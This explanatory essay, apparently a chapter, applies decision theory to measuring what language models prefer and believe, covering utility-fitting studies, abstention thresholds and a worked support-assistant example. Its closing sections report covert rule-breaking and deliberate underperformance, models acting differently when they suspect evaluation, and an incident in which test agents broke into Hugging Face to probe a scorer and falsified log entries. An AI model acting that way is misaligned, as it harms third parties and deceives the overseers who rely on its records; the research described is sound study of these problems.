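*CoinRun* (2023) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right end. When the coin was elsewhere, the standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, perhaps only because it had learned not to get stuck or killed. A second agent kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any rewards there, and reportedly did learn to pursue the coin.

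The agent that trained on the rightmost 20% did better than the bounds could guarantee. It had never seen a coin in the left half of a level, so its training behaviour was consistent with ignoring coins there. But the bounds cover every model that fits the data, however strange, and training is more likely to produce some of these models than others. It seems to have produced "go right" when the coin was always at the wall, and "reach the coin" when the coin's position varied a little. Predicting which one training will produce would require a theory of how training shapes what a system pursues. In September 2026, Levine still described such a theory as an advance to hope for.

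## What have researchers found when they fitted utility functions to language models?

Researchers have no theory that predicts what a trained system will pursue, so they have tried to measure it. Language models are convenient to study because they will answer thousands of questions about hypothetical outcomes. In 2023 economists had GPT models divide budgets among goods and checked the choices with tests related to Afriat's theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model and its version. In later experiments, researchers estimated a particular utility function.

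### Five hundred sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 sentences that each describe an outcome, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed 23 language models two sentences at a time, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the sentences in both orders. Because there were 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to select only those that seemed most informative.

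A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so they fitted a random-utility model. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the two variances add up to 1 and the model chooses the kayak over the job 84.1% of the time, the kayak's mean utility is higher by 1. If it chooses the kayak 97.7% of the time, the difference is 2.

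The fit improved and circular preferences became rarer as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) later fitted the same kind of utility model to seven newer systems, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting.

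A single ranking predicts which of two sentences a model will choose, which would be surprising if its answers were haphazard. This supports the part of P1 that forbids circular preferences. But the experiment doesn't really test the other part, that the agent can compare any two options, because the model has to answer every question. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. In Savage's theory, however, an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes also has a complete ranking, so it violates P5 rather than P1.

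The ranking alone would not determine how far apart the utilities are, as in the example of the cook who preferred six eggs to five and five to none. The spacing comes from the assumed noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, an outcome chosen 97.7% of the time has twice the utility lead of one chosen 84.1% of the time. With the logistic noise common in inverse reinforcement learning, its lead is about 2.25 times as large.

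### Lotteries with and without stated chances

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries to check the spacing between the fitted utilities. They added options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The two differed less, on average, in more capable models. In those models, the spacing estimated from noise in the choices therefore roughly matches the spacing implied by gambles, which is better evidence of a meaningful scale than the ranking alone. Like Anscombe and Aumann with their roulette wheel, the researchers stated the probabilities and assumed that the agent believed them.

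In a second test, the sentences didn't state any probabilities. The researchers found, for example, that the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of wins by individual candidates. The gap again tended to be smaller in more capable models.

The second test resembles Jeffrey's theory more than Savage's, because "A Democrat wins" is true if one of several more specific sentences is true. Applying Jeffrey's averaging rule requires the model's probability for each candidate, and the model's ranking of the sentences generally doesn't determine those probabilities.

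### Is "You receive a kayak" a constant act?

"You receive a kayak" is closer to one of Jeffrey's propositions, or to a small-world outcome like Jones's convertible, than to the fully described outcomes of Savage's constant acts. It leaves open whether there is water nearby, and it is unclear what receiving a kayak would mean for a language model. Its value is an average over the circumstances in which it might be true.

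This average mixes beliefs with values. One of the 500 outcomes is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. A model might rank this outcome low because it assigns low utility to high interest rates, or because the sentence suggests that inflation is out of control. Two models with the same values could also rank it differently because they assign different probabilities to its consequences.

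If we described an outcome more fully and then combined it with other events, the problem of the cancelled flight would return. But the experiment combines outcomes with events only in the lotteries, so Savage's postulates P2, P3 and P4, which concern such combinations, play no part in the main ranking.

### When a model may answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to estimate how models trade some lives against others. They estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They derived these exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a · ln N + b, to the utilities of different numbers N of lives in each country.

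An exchange rate like this can be large even if the underlying preference is weak. Suppose a model barely responds to the number of lives, so that a is 0.1 for both countries, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. One life in Japan then has the same utility as about ten in the United States, because 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. But if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose Japan only 59% of the time when the number of lives is the same for both countries.

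Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible for GPT-4o's apparent favouritism. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle in every comparison. When they removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries appeared. They concluded that a language model's answers are largely a product of how researchers ask the question. (They averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they reproduced the unequal treatment but not the exchange rates.)

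*Utility Engineering*, which came out a month earlier, had already argued that models can express indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and again when the researchers swapped the two options. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret "always A" as indifference. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 choice, which improved the fit for a wide range of models.

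That argument explains the car, but not the hierarchy of countries. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would have given every country the same score. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that doesn't show when it can stay neutral, or the forced choice may create one.

We could test this with Savage's idea of adding a small bonus, by offering ten lives in one country against eleven in another and keeping "No preference" as an answer. A model that values all lives equally should choose the eleven, whichever country they are in. If it still chooses "No preference" between ten and twenty, it is probably declining to compare them, in which case its ranking is incomplete, which violates P1.

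### Wording, order and other irrelevant details

Khan and colleagues found similar problems in five leading models of the time. They asked the models 180 survey questions about values, sometimes reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer. These changes often shifted the responses by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in human surveys. The researchers also had models judge job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Which style a model preferred depended on whether it rated the letters together or separately, whether it had to give reasons first, and whether the prompt called it a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

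By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different option labels. The utilities also stayed much the same when the question followed a long software-engineering task.

These findings can be reconciled. A correlation over many varied outcomes depends mostly on the large differences, such as that between an asteroid strike and $500,000, so it can stay high even when close comparisons change with the wording. Also, all these variations forced a choice between two options, so they didn't test what happens when a model can say it is indifferent.

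*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds the same mixture of order and sensitivity. When a model answers with a single token (a word or part of one), it chooses by exactly the logistic rule that economists use for noisy choice, so we can read the numbers it computes for each possible answer as utilities. As in the two-room world, this fit alone is not evidence of preference. The utilities must also stay consistent from one menu to another. They were fairly consistent when the differences between options were economically meaningful, but features that should have made no difference also influenced the models' choices.

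In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that two imaginary currencies, Tanas and Tenits, had equal value, and then offered them choices between safe and risky amounts. In one study, they mentioned that people had preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. That preference is no evidence of which currency people like, because 28 is more than 26, yet the models' choices followed the cue. An observer who fitted a utility function to these choices might conclude that the models valued one currency more than the other.

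Consistency can also fail when a model judges on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives a model a person's description of what they want, then asks it about single items and about pairs of offers. As the title reports, the two kinds of answers don't fit a single set of dollar values for the items, as they would if the model's judgments were consistent.

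### Choosing a task and then doing it

For many of these questions, the model's answer has no consequences for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how researchers have increasingly turned from survey questions to choices in detailed scenarios. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the principles a model states with what it chooses in concrete situations, such as when it controls a trolley heading for five people. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such scenarios are still hypothetical.

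Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models picked which of two questions to answer, which of two professional assignments to start, or whether to do a shorter or longer version of the same task. The researchers cut the professional assignments short, but the models didn't know they would. This avoids the problem with kayaks, because the model can carry out either option.

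The models had clear preferences. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted utilities usually implied that a model would choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular about 97% of the time.

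More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, but this depends on how we treat a model that favours options in one position. If a model always chooses the first option and we randomise the order, its choices between tasks are random, so a quarter of all sets of three tasks form a circle. Mazeika and colleagues would call this model indifferent, while Wang and colleagues count it as incoherent. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and circularity weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions. For professional assignments, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

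The utilities in this experiment apply to tasks, so we can't infer from them whether a model cares about the results of its work. The experiment also had no uncertain results, so there were no probabilities to measure. Wang and colleagues warn that the features they used to label tasks may not be what drives the choices.

### Do the utilities motivate anything?

If a fitted utility function describes a model's preferences, it should also predict what the model does in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The test used a different question format but still measured only stated preferences.

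Zhou and Ackerman tried using the utilities as incentives. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, or to translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models, which were not shown the promise, then judged the texts.

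| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a special effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges could tell the difference. The last also suggests that the models don't ignore the promised outcome.

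If effort is free, a model that maximises expected utility should try as hard as it can for any outcome that is better than nothing, however it ranks that outcome. This could explain the first result, except that an instruction to make a special effort improved the texts, so the model wasn't already trying as hard as it could. The forced choices also don't show which outcomes the model considers better than nothing, since they only compare the outcomes with one another. The first result could also arise because the model doesn't believe the sponsor is real.

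Other evidence is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the recipient of a donation affected how long models persisted with the task that led to it. So values may sometimes affect effort, even though the fitted rankings didn't affect it in the writing tasks.

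The newest comparison, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), estimates models' preferences separately from standard one-off decisions and from strategic games. The estimates from one-off decisions gave more weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment than the estimates from games did. A utility function estimated from one kind of choice therefore gave the wrong weights for the other, although both involved payoffs.

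### Asking for beliefs as well as decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Savage's framework, with states, acts and probabilities. The researchers gave four models medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. They first asked each model how likely it was that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the disutility each model assigned to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

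Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the patient is 30% likely to be ill, the expected costs are

- 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness
- 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out
- 0.5 for deferring.

The model should diagnose the illness if the probability is above 50%, rule it out if the probability is below 12.5%, and defer in between. From these two thresholds, an observer can work out the ratios between the losses. The range of probabilities across patients serves the same purpose as Savage's coin tosses. As with other utilities, the overall scale is arbitrary.

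Choices alone don't show how much of an expected loss comes from the model's beliefs and how much from its values. Asking the model for its probability is meant to separate the two, but this works only if the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose the odds of illness it acts on are always half those it reports. The true switching points are then 33% and 7%, and a missed illness counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm instead of four times.

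Yamin and colleagues found that their estimates hardly changed when they added random errors to the reported probabilities, averaged five reports, or asked for the probability in another way. But a constant distortion like this one wouldn't cancel out as random errors tend to. They also assume state-independent utility, meaning that a correct diagnosis is equally good, and a deferral equally bad, whether or not the patient is ill.

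The fitted costs predicted between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs the models reported predicted only between 24% and 60%. Some decisions were easy to predict because in some settings the models deferred nearly every time. We can predict these deferrals by assigning deferral a low cost, but we then learn little about how the model compares the two kinds of mistake.

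When the prompt included the probability a model had given earlier, the fitted costs predicted 85% to 100% of the model's decisions. But including that probability also changed the costs. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost, even though the probability was their own.

This is a problem for separating beliefs from values. When a doctor gave the wife a new probability that her husband would recover, we assumed her utilities stayed the same. That assumption fails for these models. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much the models' decisions would improve if they gave them accurate probabilities and the costs stayed fixed. Their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). When they used the costs fitted after the change, the correlation was 0.75.

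Telling the models which costs to use worked better. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though they often fell short or overshot. Predictions that kept the beliefs fixed and used the newly fitted costs had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual improvement. Dividing a model's decisions into beliefs and values can therefore be useful even if one sometimes changes with the other.

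| Study | Options | Probabilities | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | sentences about the world | stated in some lotteries | a sentence means the same thing in every comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | tasks the model then does | none | the labels capture what the model responds to |
| Zhou and Ackerman | better or worse writing | not measured | the model believes that good writing helps to bring about the outcome |
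| Yamin and colleagues | diagnose, rule out or defer | reported by the model | the model acts on its reports, and costs don't depend on the state in other ways |

### Treating each word as a decision

Inverse reinforcement learning seems well suited to language models because writing a text is a sequential task with known transitions. The situation is the text so far, and each action adds the next token to it. Researchers have mostly used inverse reinforcement learning to improve training. For example, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) extract rewards from example texts and train models on whole sequences, whereas ordinary training imitates one token at a time.

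*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, ordinary training on example texts is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The logarithm of each token's probability equals its reward plus the change in a potential, as in potential shaping. When these are summed over a complete answer, the potentials cancel except for the starting one, which depends only on the prompt. So if a model gives one answer to a prompt probability 0.02 and another probability 0.01, the first has a total reward higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

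This recovers a reward that is useful for further training, but we learn little about values from it. More probable answers get higher rewards by construction, whether they are probable because they are helpful or because they contain a popular phrase. The two-room world had a similar solution, in which the rewards were the logarithms of the agent's choice probabilities.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models to infer the rewards that implicitly guide them. One method it describes assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features and looks for weights that separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives as clearly as possible. The inferred reward therefore depends on which features the researcher includes. Changing the environment, which helped identify rewards in the example with rooms, is also harder because,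 when a model writes on its own, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so there are no transition probabilities to vary.

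## Can a deployed system's task behaviour meet Savage's conditions?

Most organisations that use a language model don't run experiments on its preferences. They have a task log, the record of what people asked the system and what it did. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to handle support tickets. The assistant drafts a reply to each ticket, then either sends it or passes the ticket on to a human. A right answer has a utility of 1, passing on 0, and a wrong answer −c. If the assistant thinks its draft is right with probability p, sending it is worth p − c(1 − p), so it should send the draft when

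p > c/(1 + c).

In other words, the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), must be greater than c.

Suppose the log covers many kinds of ticket, and the assistant answers exactly those kinds on which more than 80% of its drafts are right. This behaviour fits an assistant that has c = 4 and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. It also fits an overconfident assistant that puts the odds of a draft being right at twice their true value but gives mistakes twice the weight, with c = 8.

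| Share of drafts that are right | Calibrated assistant's probability | Value of answering (c = 4) | Overconfident assistant's probability | Value of answering (c = 8) | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.857 | −0.29 | pass on |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.889 | 0 | either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.947 | 0.53 | answer |

Any assistant that multiplies the true odds by k and has c = 4k would produce the same log, so the log determines only the ratio c/k. Training with a reward of 1 for right answers and −4 for wrong ones wouldn't favour the calibrated assistant either, because both assistants would have received the same score on every ticket. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

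### A box of sealed replies

We can tell the two assistants apart by offering them the same outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose the company prepares 100 replies to a ticket, of which reviewers have found 85 right and 15 wrong. The assistant can send one at random, without reading it, or pass the ticket on. Sending is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 to the calibrated assistant, so it sends a reply, but only 0.85 − 0.15 × 8 = −0.35 to the overconfident assistant, so it passes the ticket on.

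This choice shows only whether c is below or above 85/15 (about 5.7). To measure c more precisely, we can vary the number of right replies in the box. The calibrated assistant is indifferent at 80, while the overconfident one declines at 88 and accepts at 89. Once we know c, we can calculate k from the log.

But the assistant must use the 85% as given. If the overconfident assistant doubles those odds too, it will accept the gamble and look calibrated. The assistant must also weigh a wrong sealed reply as heavily as a wrong draft of its own. A calibrated assistant with c = 4 for its own mistakes and c = 8 for mistakes in sealed replies would decline the gamble, and we would wrongly call it overconfident.

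Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a similar test on 12 versions of four small open models. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. The prompt also set the stakes with a threshold t, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. With t = 0.8, this is the c = 4 utility function on a different scale. The average score was 0.037, on a measure where a model that followed the stated stakes exactly would score 1 and a model that ignored them would score 0.

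Such a model may still have a c of its own, which it applies regardless of the prompt. But a company that writes "mistakes cost four times as much" in the prompt can't assume that its assistant has c = 4.

### What more tickets would show

Suppose the company has only four kinds of ticket, whose drafts are right 96%, 88%, 76% and 50% of the time, and the assistant answers only the first two kinds. Its threshold could then be anywhere from 76% to 88%, and c/k from about 3.2 to 7.3. Further kinds of ticket would narrow this range, but more tickets of the same four kinds wouldn't.

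The company also can't tell from the log how accurate the assistant would have been on the tickets it passed on. To find out, the company has to make it answer those too and check the replies. Moon asked every question with an instruction never to abstain, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) began with questions that offered no option to abstain. But a model's answer can change with the prompt, so the forced answer may not be the one in which the model had low confidence.

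P1 requires a single ranking of acts, but a log may combine several. Suppose an update raises the assistant's threshold from 70% to 90% halfway through the year. If we pool the year's data, the assistant seems to answer about half of the tickets that fall between those thresholds, and we might mistake it for a noisy system with a threshold of 80%. We can avoid this by splitting the log at the update, provided it records the model version and the full prompt.

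A small change to the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to a prompt with a stated threshold of 75%, the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% multiplies the penalty for a mistake by nine, yet abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The line may add an act to the menu, because without it a model may not treat abstaining as an available reply. If so, we misjudged which options the model was choosing between.

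Moon found that without the line, some models' choices fitted no threshold rule. For one version, no fixed belief could explain the decisions on up to 40% of the questions. For example, the model might abstain at one threshold and answer at a higher one. Moon didn't use random sampling, so chance can't account for these reversals. Collecting more choices of this kind would only confirm that no single probability and threshold rule fits them.

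Random choice is easier to study in software than in people, because we can run the same version on the same ticket a thousand times. If the decision varies between runs, we can measure as precisely as we like how often the system answers, but we still have to assume a form for the noise to turn that frequency into a strength of preference.

### The observer's categories

If the assistant always makes the same decision on the same ticket, but its decisions vary within one kind of ticket, the log's categories may be too coarse. Suppose its refund drafts are right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for domestic orders and 65% for foreign ones. The assistant answers the domestic tickets and passes the rest on. If the log doesn't record where an order came from, the assistant seems to choose at random which refund tickets to answer, although it follows its threshold exactly.

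The observer also decides what counts as an outcome. "Right answer" could mean that the reply was true, that the customer was satisfied, or that nobody reopened the ticket. Even simple quiz questions raise this problem. Moon compared two automatic graders with human-checked labels on 240 replies. The language-model grader agreed with the labels 97% of the time, and the text-matching grader 84%. Whether the models' decisions detectably followed their stated confidence depended on which grader Moon used.

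A company may also assume that the values it states in the prompt are the ones that guide the assistant's choices. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models the same payoffs as our assistant, with stated penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. The confidence threshold for answering should therefore have risen from 9% to 99%, but the models abstained about equally often at every penalty. On a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51%, yet it still answered most of them when the penalty was 10 or more.

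If a model really is 51% sure and maximises expected utility, answering implies that its c is at most about 1. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal probability may be higher than the one it reports. It could therefore answer either because it gives little weight to the stated penalty or because it is almost certain despite reporting 51%.

### Choices the log doesn't contain

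For a single ticket, we can take the states to be "the draft is right" and "the draft is wrong". The three outcomes then give nine possible acts, but the assistant chooses only between sending the draft and passing the ticket on. Passing on is a constant act, because the ticket goes to a human whether or not the draft is right, and it is the only constant act in the log.

The company could add one by letting the assistant send a reply that a human has already checked, which gives the customer a right answer in both states. Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts that the agent doesn't rank equally, so we wouldn't have to ask the assistant to value a wrong answer in every state. We can now measure its beliefs without knowing c by offering a choice between

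- having a reviewer check the draft, who sends it if it is right and passes the ticket on if it is wrong;
- a known chance q that the customer gets a human-checked reply, with the ticket passed on otherwise.

Neither option can give the customer a wrong answer, so c doesn't affect the choice. On tickets where 80% of the drafts are right, the calibrated assistant switches between the options at q = 0.8 and the overconfident assistant switches at q = 0.889. No log can contain the full ranking that P1 and P6 require, but a modest number of added choices could narrow the estimates of both p and c.

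Other gaps call for a change in the environment. Unlike acts in Savage's theory, an assistant's choices can affect the states it faces later. Suppose humans add their replies to a help page, which makes the assistant more accurate in future. An assistant with c = 2 would normally answer above 67%. If it values the improvement to the help page at 0.4 for each ticket it passes on, it answers only when

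p − 2(1 − p) > 0.4,

which again gives a threshold of 80%. Sealed replies don't distinguish it from the calibrated assistant with c = 4. Subtracting 0.4 from its three utilities (1, 0.4 and −2) and dividing by 0.6 gives 1, 0 and −4, so the two have the same utility function up to scale. The difference lies in what "passing on" includes. If the company stops updating the help page, the threshold of the assistant that valued the updates falls to 67%, while the other assistant's stays at 80%.

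### What no choice would settle

Suppose the company could offer all nine acts and any mixture of them, and the choices fitted a calibrated assistant with c = 4. On tickets where 80% of drafts are right, the same choices would also fit an assistant that thinks 89% are right and cares twice as much about everything that happens when the draft is wrong, perhaps because it takes a wrong draft as a sign that the customer has a serious problem. This is the same reweighting of probability against utility as before, and only a proxy like the drug trial, with its own assumptions, could help tell the two assistants apart.

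The choices would also fit an anti-rational assistant that likes wrong answers but always picks the option it likes least. Offering more sealed replies would not rule this out.

Some distinctions fall between these cases and the ones that new choices can settle, because nobody has thought of them yet. If true replies have satisfied every customer so far, we can use a ticket where the truth is unwelcome to test whether the assistant chooses replies for their truth or for customer satisfaction. But we can only design this test after noticing that the two might differ.

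### Tests and real use

Reviewers know which of the sealed replies are wrong, and the company can hardly send those to real customers, so it will want to offer the box in a test with imaginary ones. If the assistant can tell that the customers are imaginary, the added choices belong to a different small world from the choices in the log, with different outcomes.

Suppose the assistant is calibrated and has c = 4 in real use, but in a test it expects examiners to punish mistakes and acts as if c were 8. It therefore declines the box with 85 right replies. If we combine the test's c = 8 with the log's c/k = 4, we get k = 2 and wrongly conclude that the assistant is overconfident.

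The system need not be certain that it is in a test. If it assigns a 75% probability to being in one, and treats mistakes in tests as harmless but right answers as valuable as ever, its effective c is 0.25 × 4 = 1. It will then accept any box with more than 50 right replies.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this reasoning and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that awareness of being evaluated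 explained part of the improvement.

One check is to include ordinary tickets in the test. If the assistant's threshold on them differs from the 80% in the log, the test has changed something. If the threshold is the same, that is reassuring about ordinary tickets, but the assistant may still recognise the test from the sealed replies.

### Does the company need a unique answer?

For many purposes, the difference between the calibrated and overconfident assistants doesn't matter. They do the same thing with every ticket, so the company can predict next month's workload without knowing which one it has. If a wrong answer costs the company four times as much as a right one earns, both assistants serve it equally well. Bellot and colleagues make a similar point about grounded systems, whose choices in the original environment are in principle predictable from data. The overconfident assistant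 isn't grounded, because it misjudges its own accuracy, but the company can still predict its choices from the log as long as the tickets and the assistant stay the same.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose the company tells the assistant how accurate its drafts are. The calibrated assistant learns nothing new. The overconfident assistant, if it believes the figures and keeps c = 8, will now pass on every ticket with an accuracy between 80% and 89%. If a fifth of all tickets are in that range, the human staff will have much more work. Predicting what the assistant will do with the next ticket also doesn't show whether it cares about the right things.

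The company could avoid part of the problem by taking the decision away from the assistant. The assistant would report its confidence, and other software would send the draft only if that confidence passed a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this rule on the very difficult questions, at penalties of 10 or more. It improved the average score of all ten models they list, but every score remained below the zero that a model could have earned by never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well.

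Correcting the confidence first can help if the correction suits the new questions. Moon took a model's own estimate of whether its answer was right and adjusted it to match the model's actual accuracy. When the adjustment was based on the same set of questions, at t = 0.5 the external threshold clearly beat the prompt with the abstention line, though its advantage was uncertain at t = 0.75. When Moon calibrated the estimate on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the external threshold did worse than that prompt at t = 0.75. If a company uses an external threshold, its log reflects the c the company chose and provides little evidence about the assistant's c.

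### Evidence from inside the model

We may be able to learn things from a model's internal activity that we can't learn from its choices. Kumaran and colleagues asked four large models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the models' confidence in their answers. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention, with effects roughly ten times as large as those of other features of the questions.

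In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activity directly. They calculated the average difference in activity between questions the model was confident about and questions it wasn't. Adding this difference while the model answered other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. In their statistical analysis, most of the effect came from a change in confidence, and less from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

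This is better evidence than any log provides that a model has something like a belief and a separate threshold. But it still wouldn't distinguish our two assistants, because Kumaran and colleagues rescale a model's confidence to match its accuracy before they estimate its threshold. If the rescaling worked perfectly, both assistants would have an estimated threshold of 80%, which we already knew from the log.

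The direction Kumaran and colleagues used to change the model's activity may also mix confidence with a preference for answering. They chose the confident questions by comparing the probability the model gave its best answer with the probability it gave abstaining, which already depends on how strongly the model disfavours wrong answers. Models' verbally reported confidence also helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the other measure, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state, so a single number p may be too simple.

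We might learn more by comparing the assistant's internal activity across choices. If its activity on its own drafts resembled its activity when we told it that a sealed reply had an 89% chance of being right, we would have some reason to think it was 89% confident in those drafts. We would still need evidence that the activity represents a probability.

### Judging motive after the Hugging Face incident

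In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to separate the agents' beliefs from their aims. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents broke in. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined its team.

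The agents searched for private data that might contain solutions to their tasks or reveal how the automatic scorer worked, so their actions fitted more than one aim. To judge between these aims, the investigators read the agents' unedited written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine researchers. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little reason to look for genuine solutions.

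The written reasoning also showed that the agents falsely believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their result. They had found a way to produce the result they needed, and METR understands that submitting it would have earned a perfect score, but they did not submit it because of this belief. An observer who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they wanted something other than to pass.

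Even so, the motives were hard to separate. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR considers the distinction often ambiguous. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. They also worried that the model doing the analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it was deceptive. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

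The agents' choices also partly determined what the log contained. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. In the support example, we assumed that the assistant couldn't change its own record in the log.

The investigators couldn't offer the agents new choices because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents and said that not even its own researchers could use it. The agents were also taking a test and reasoning about its scorer, so their motives there may be a poor guide to what the same models would pursue in ordinary use. The inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to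 cover both questions, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
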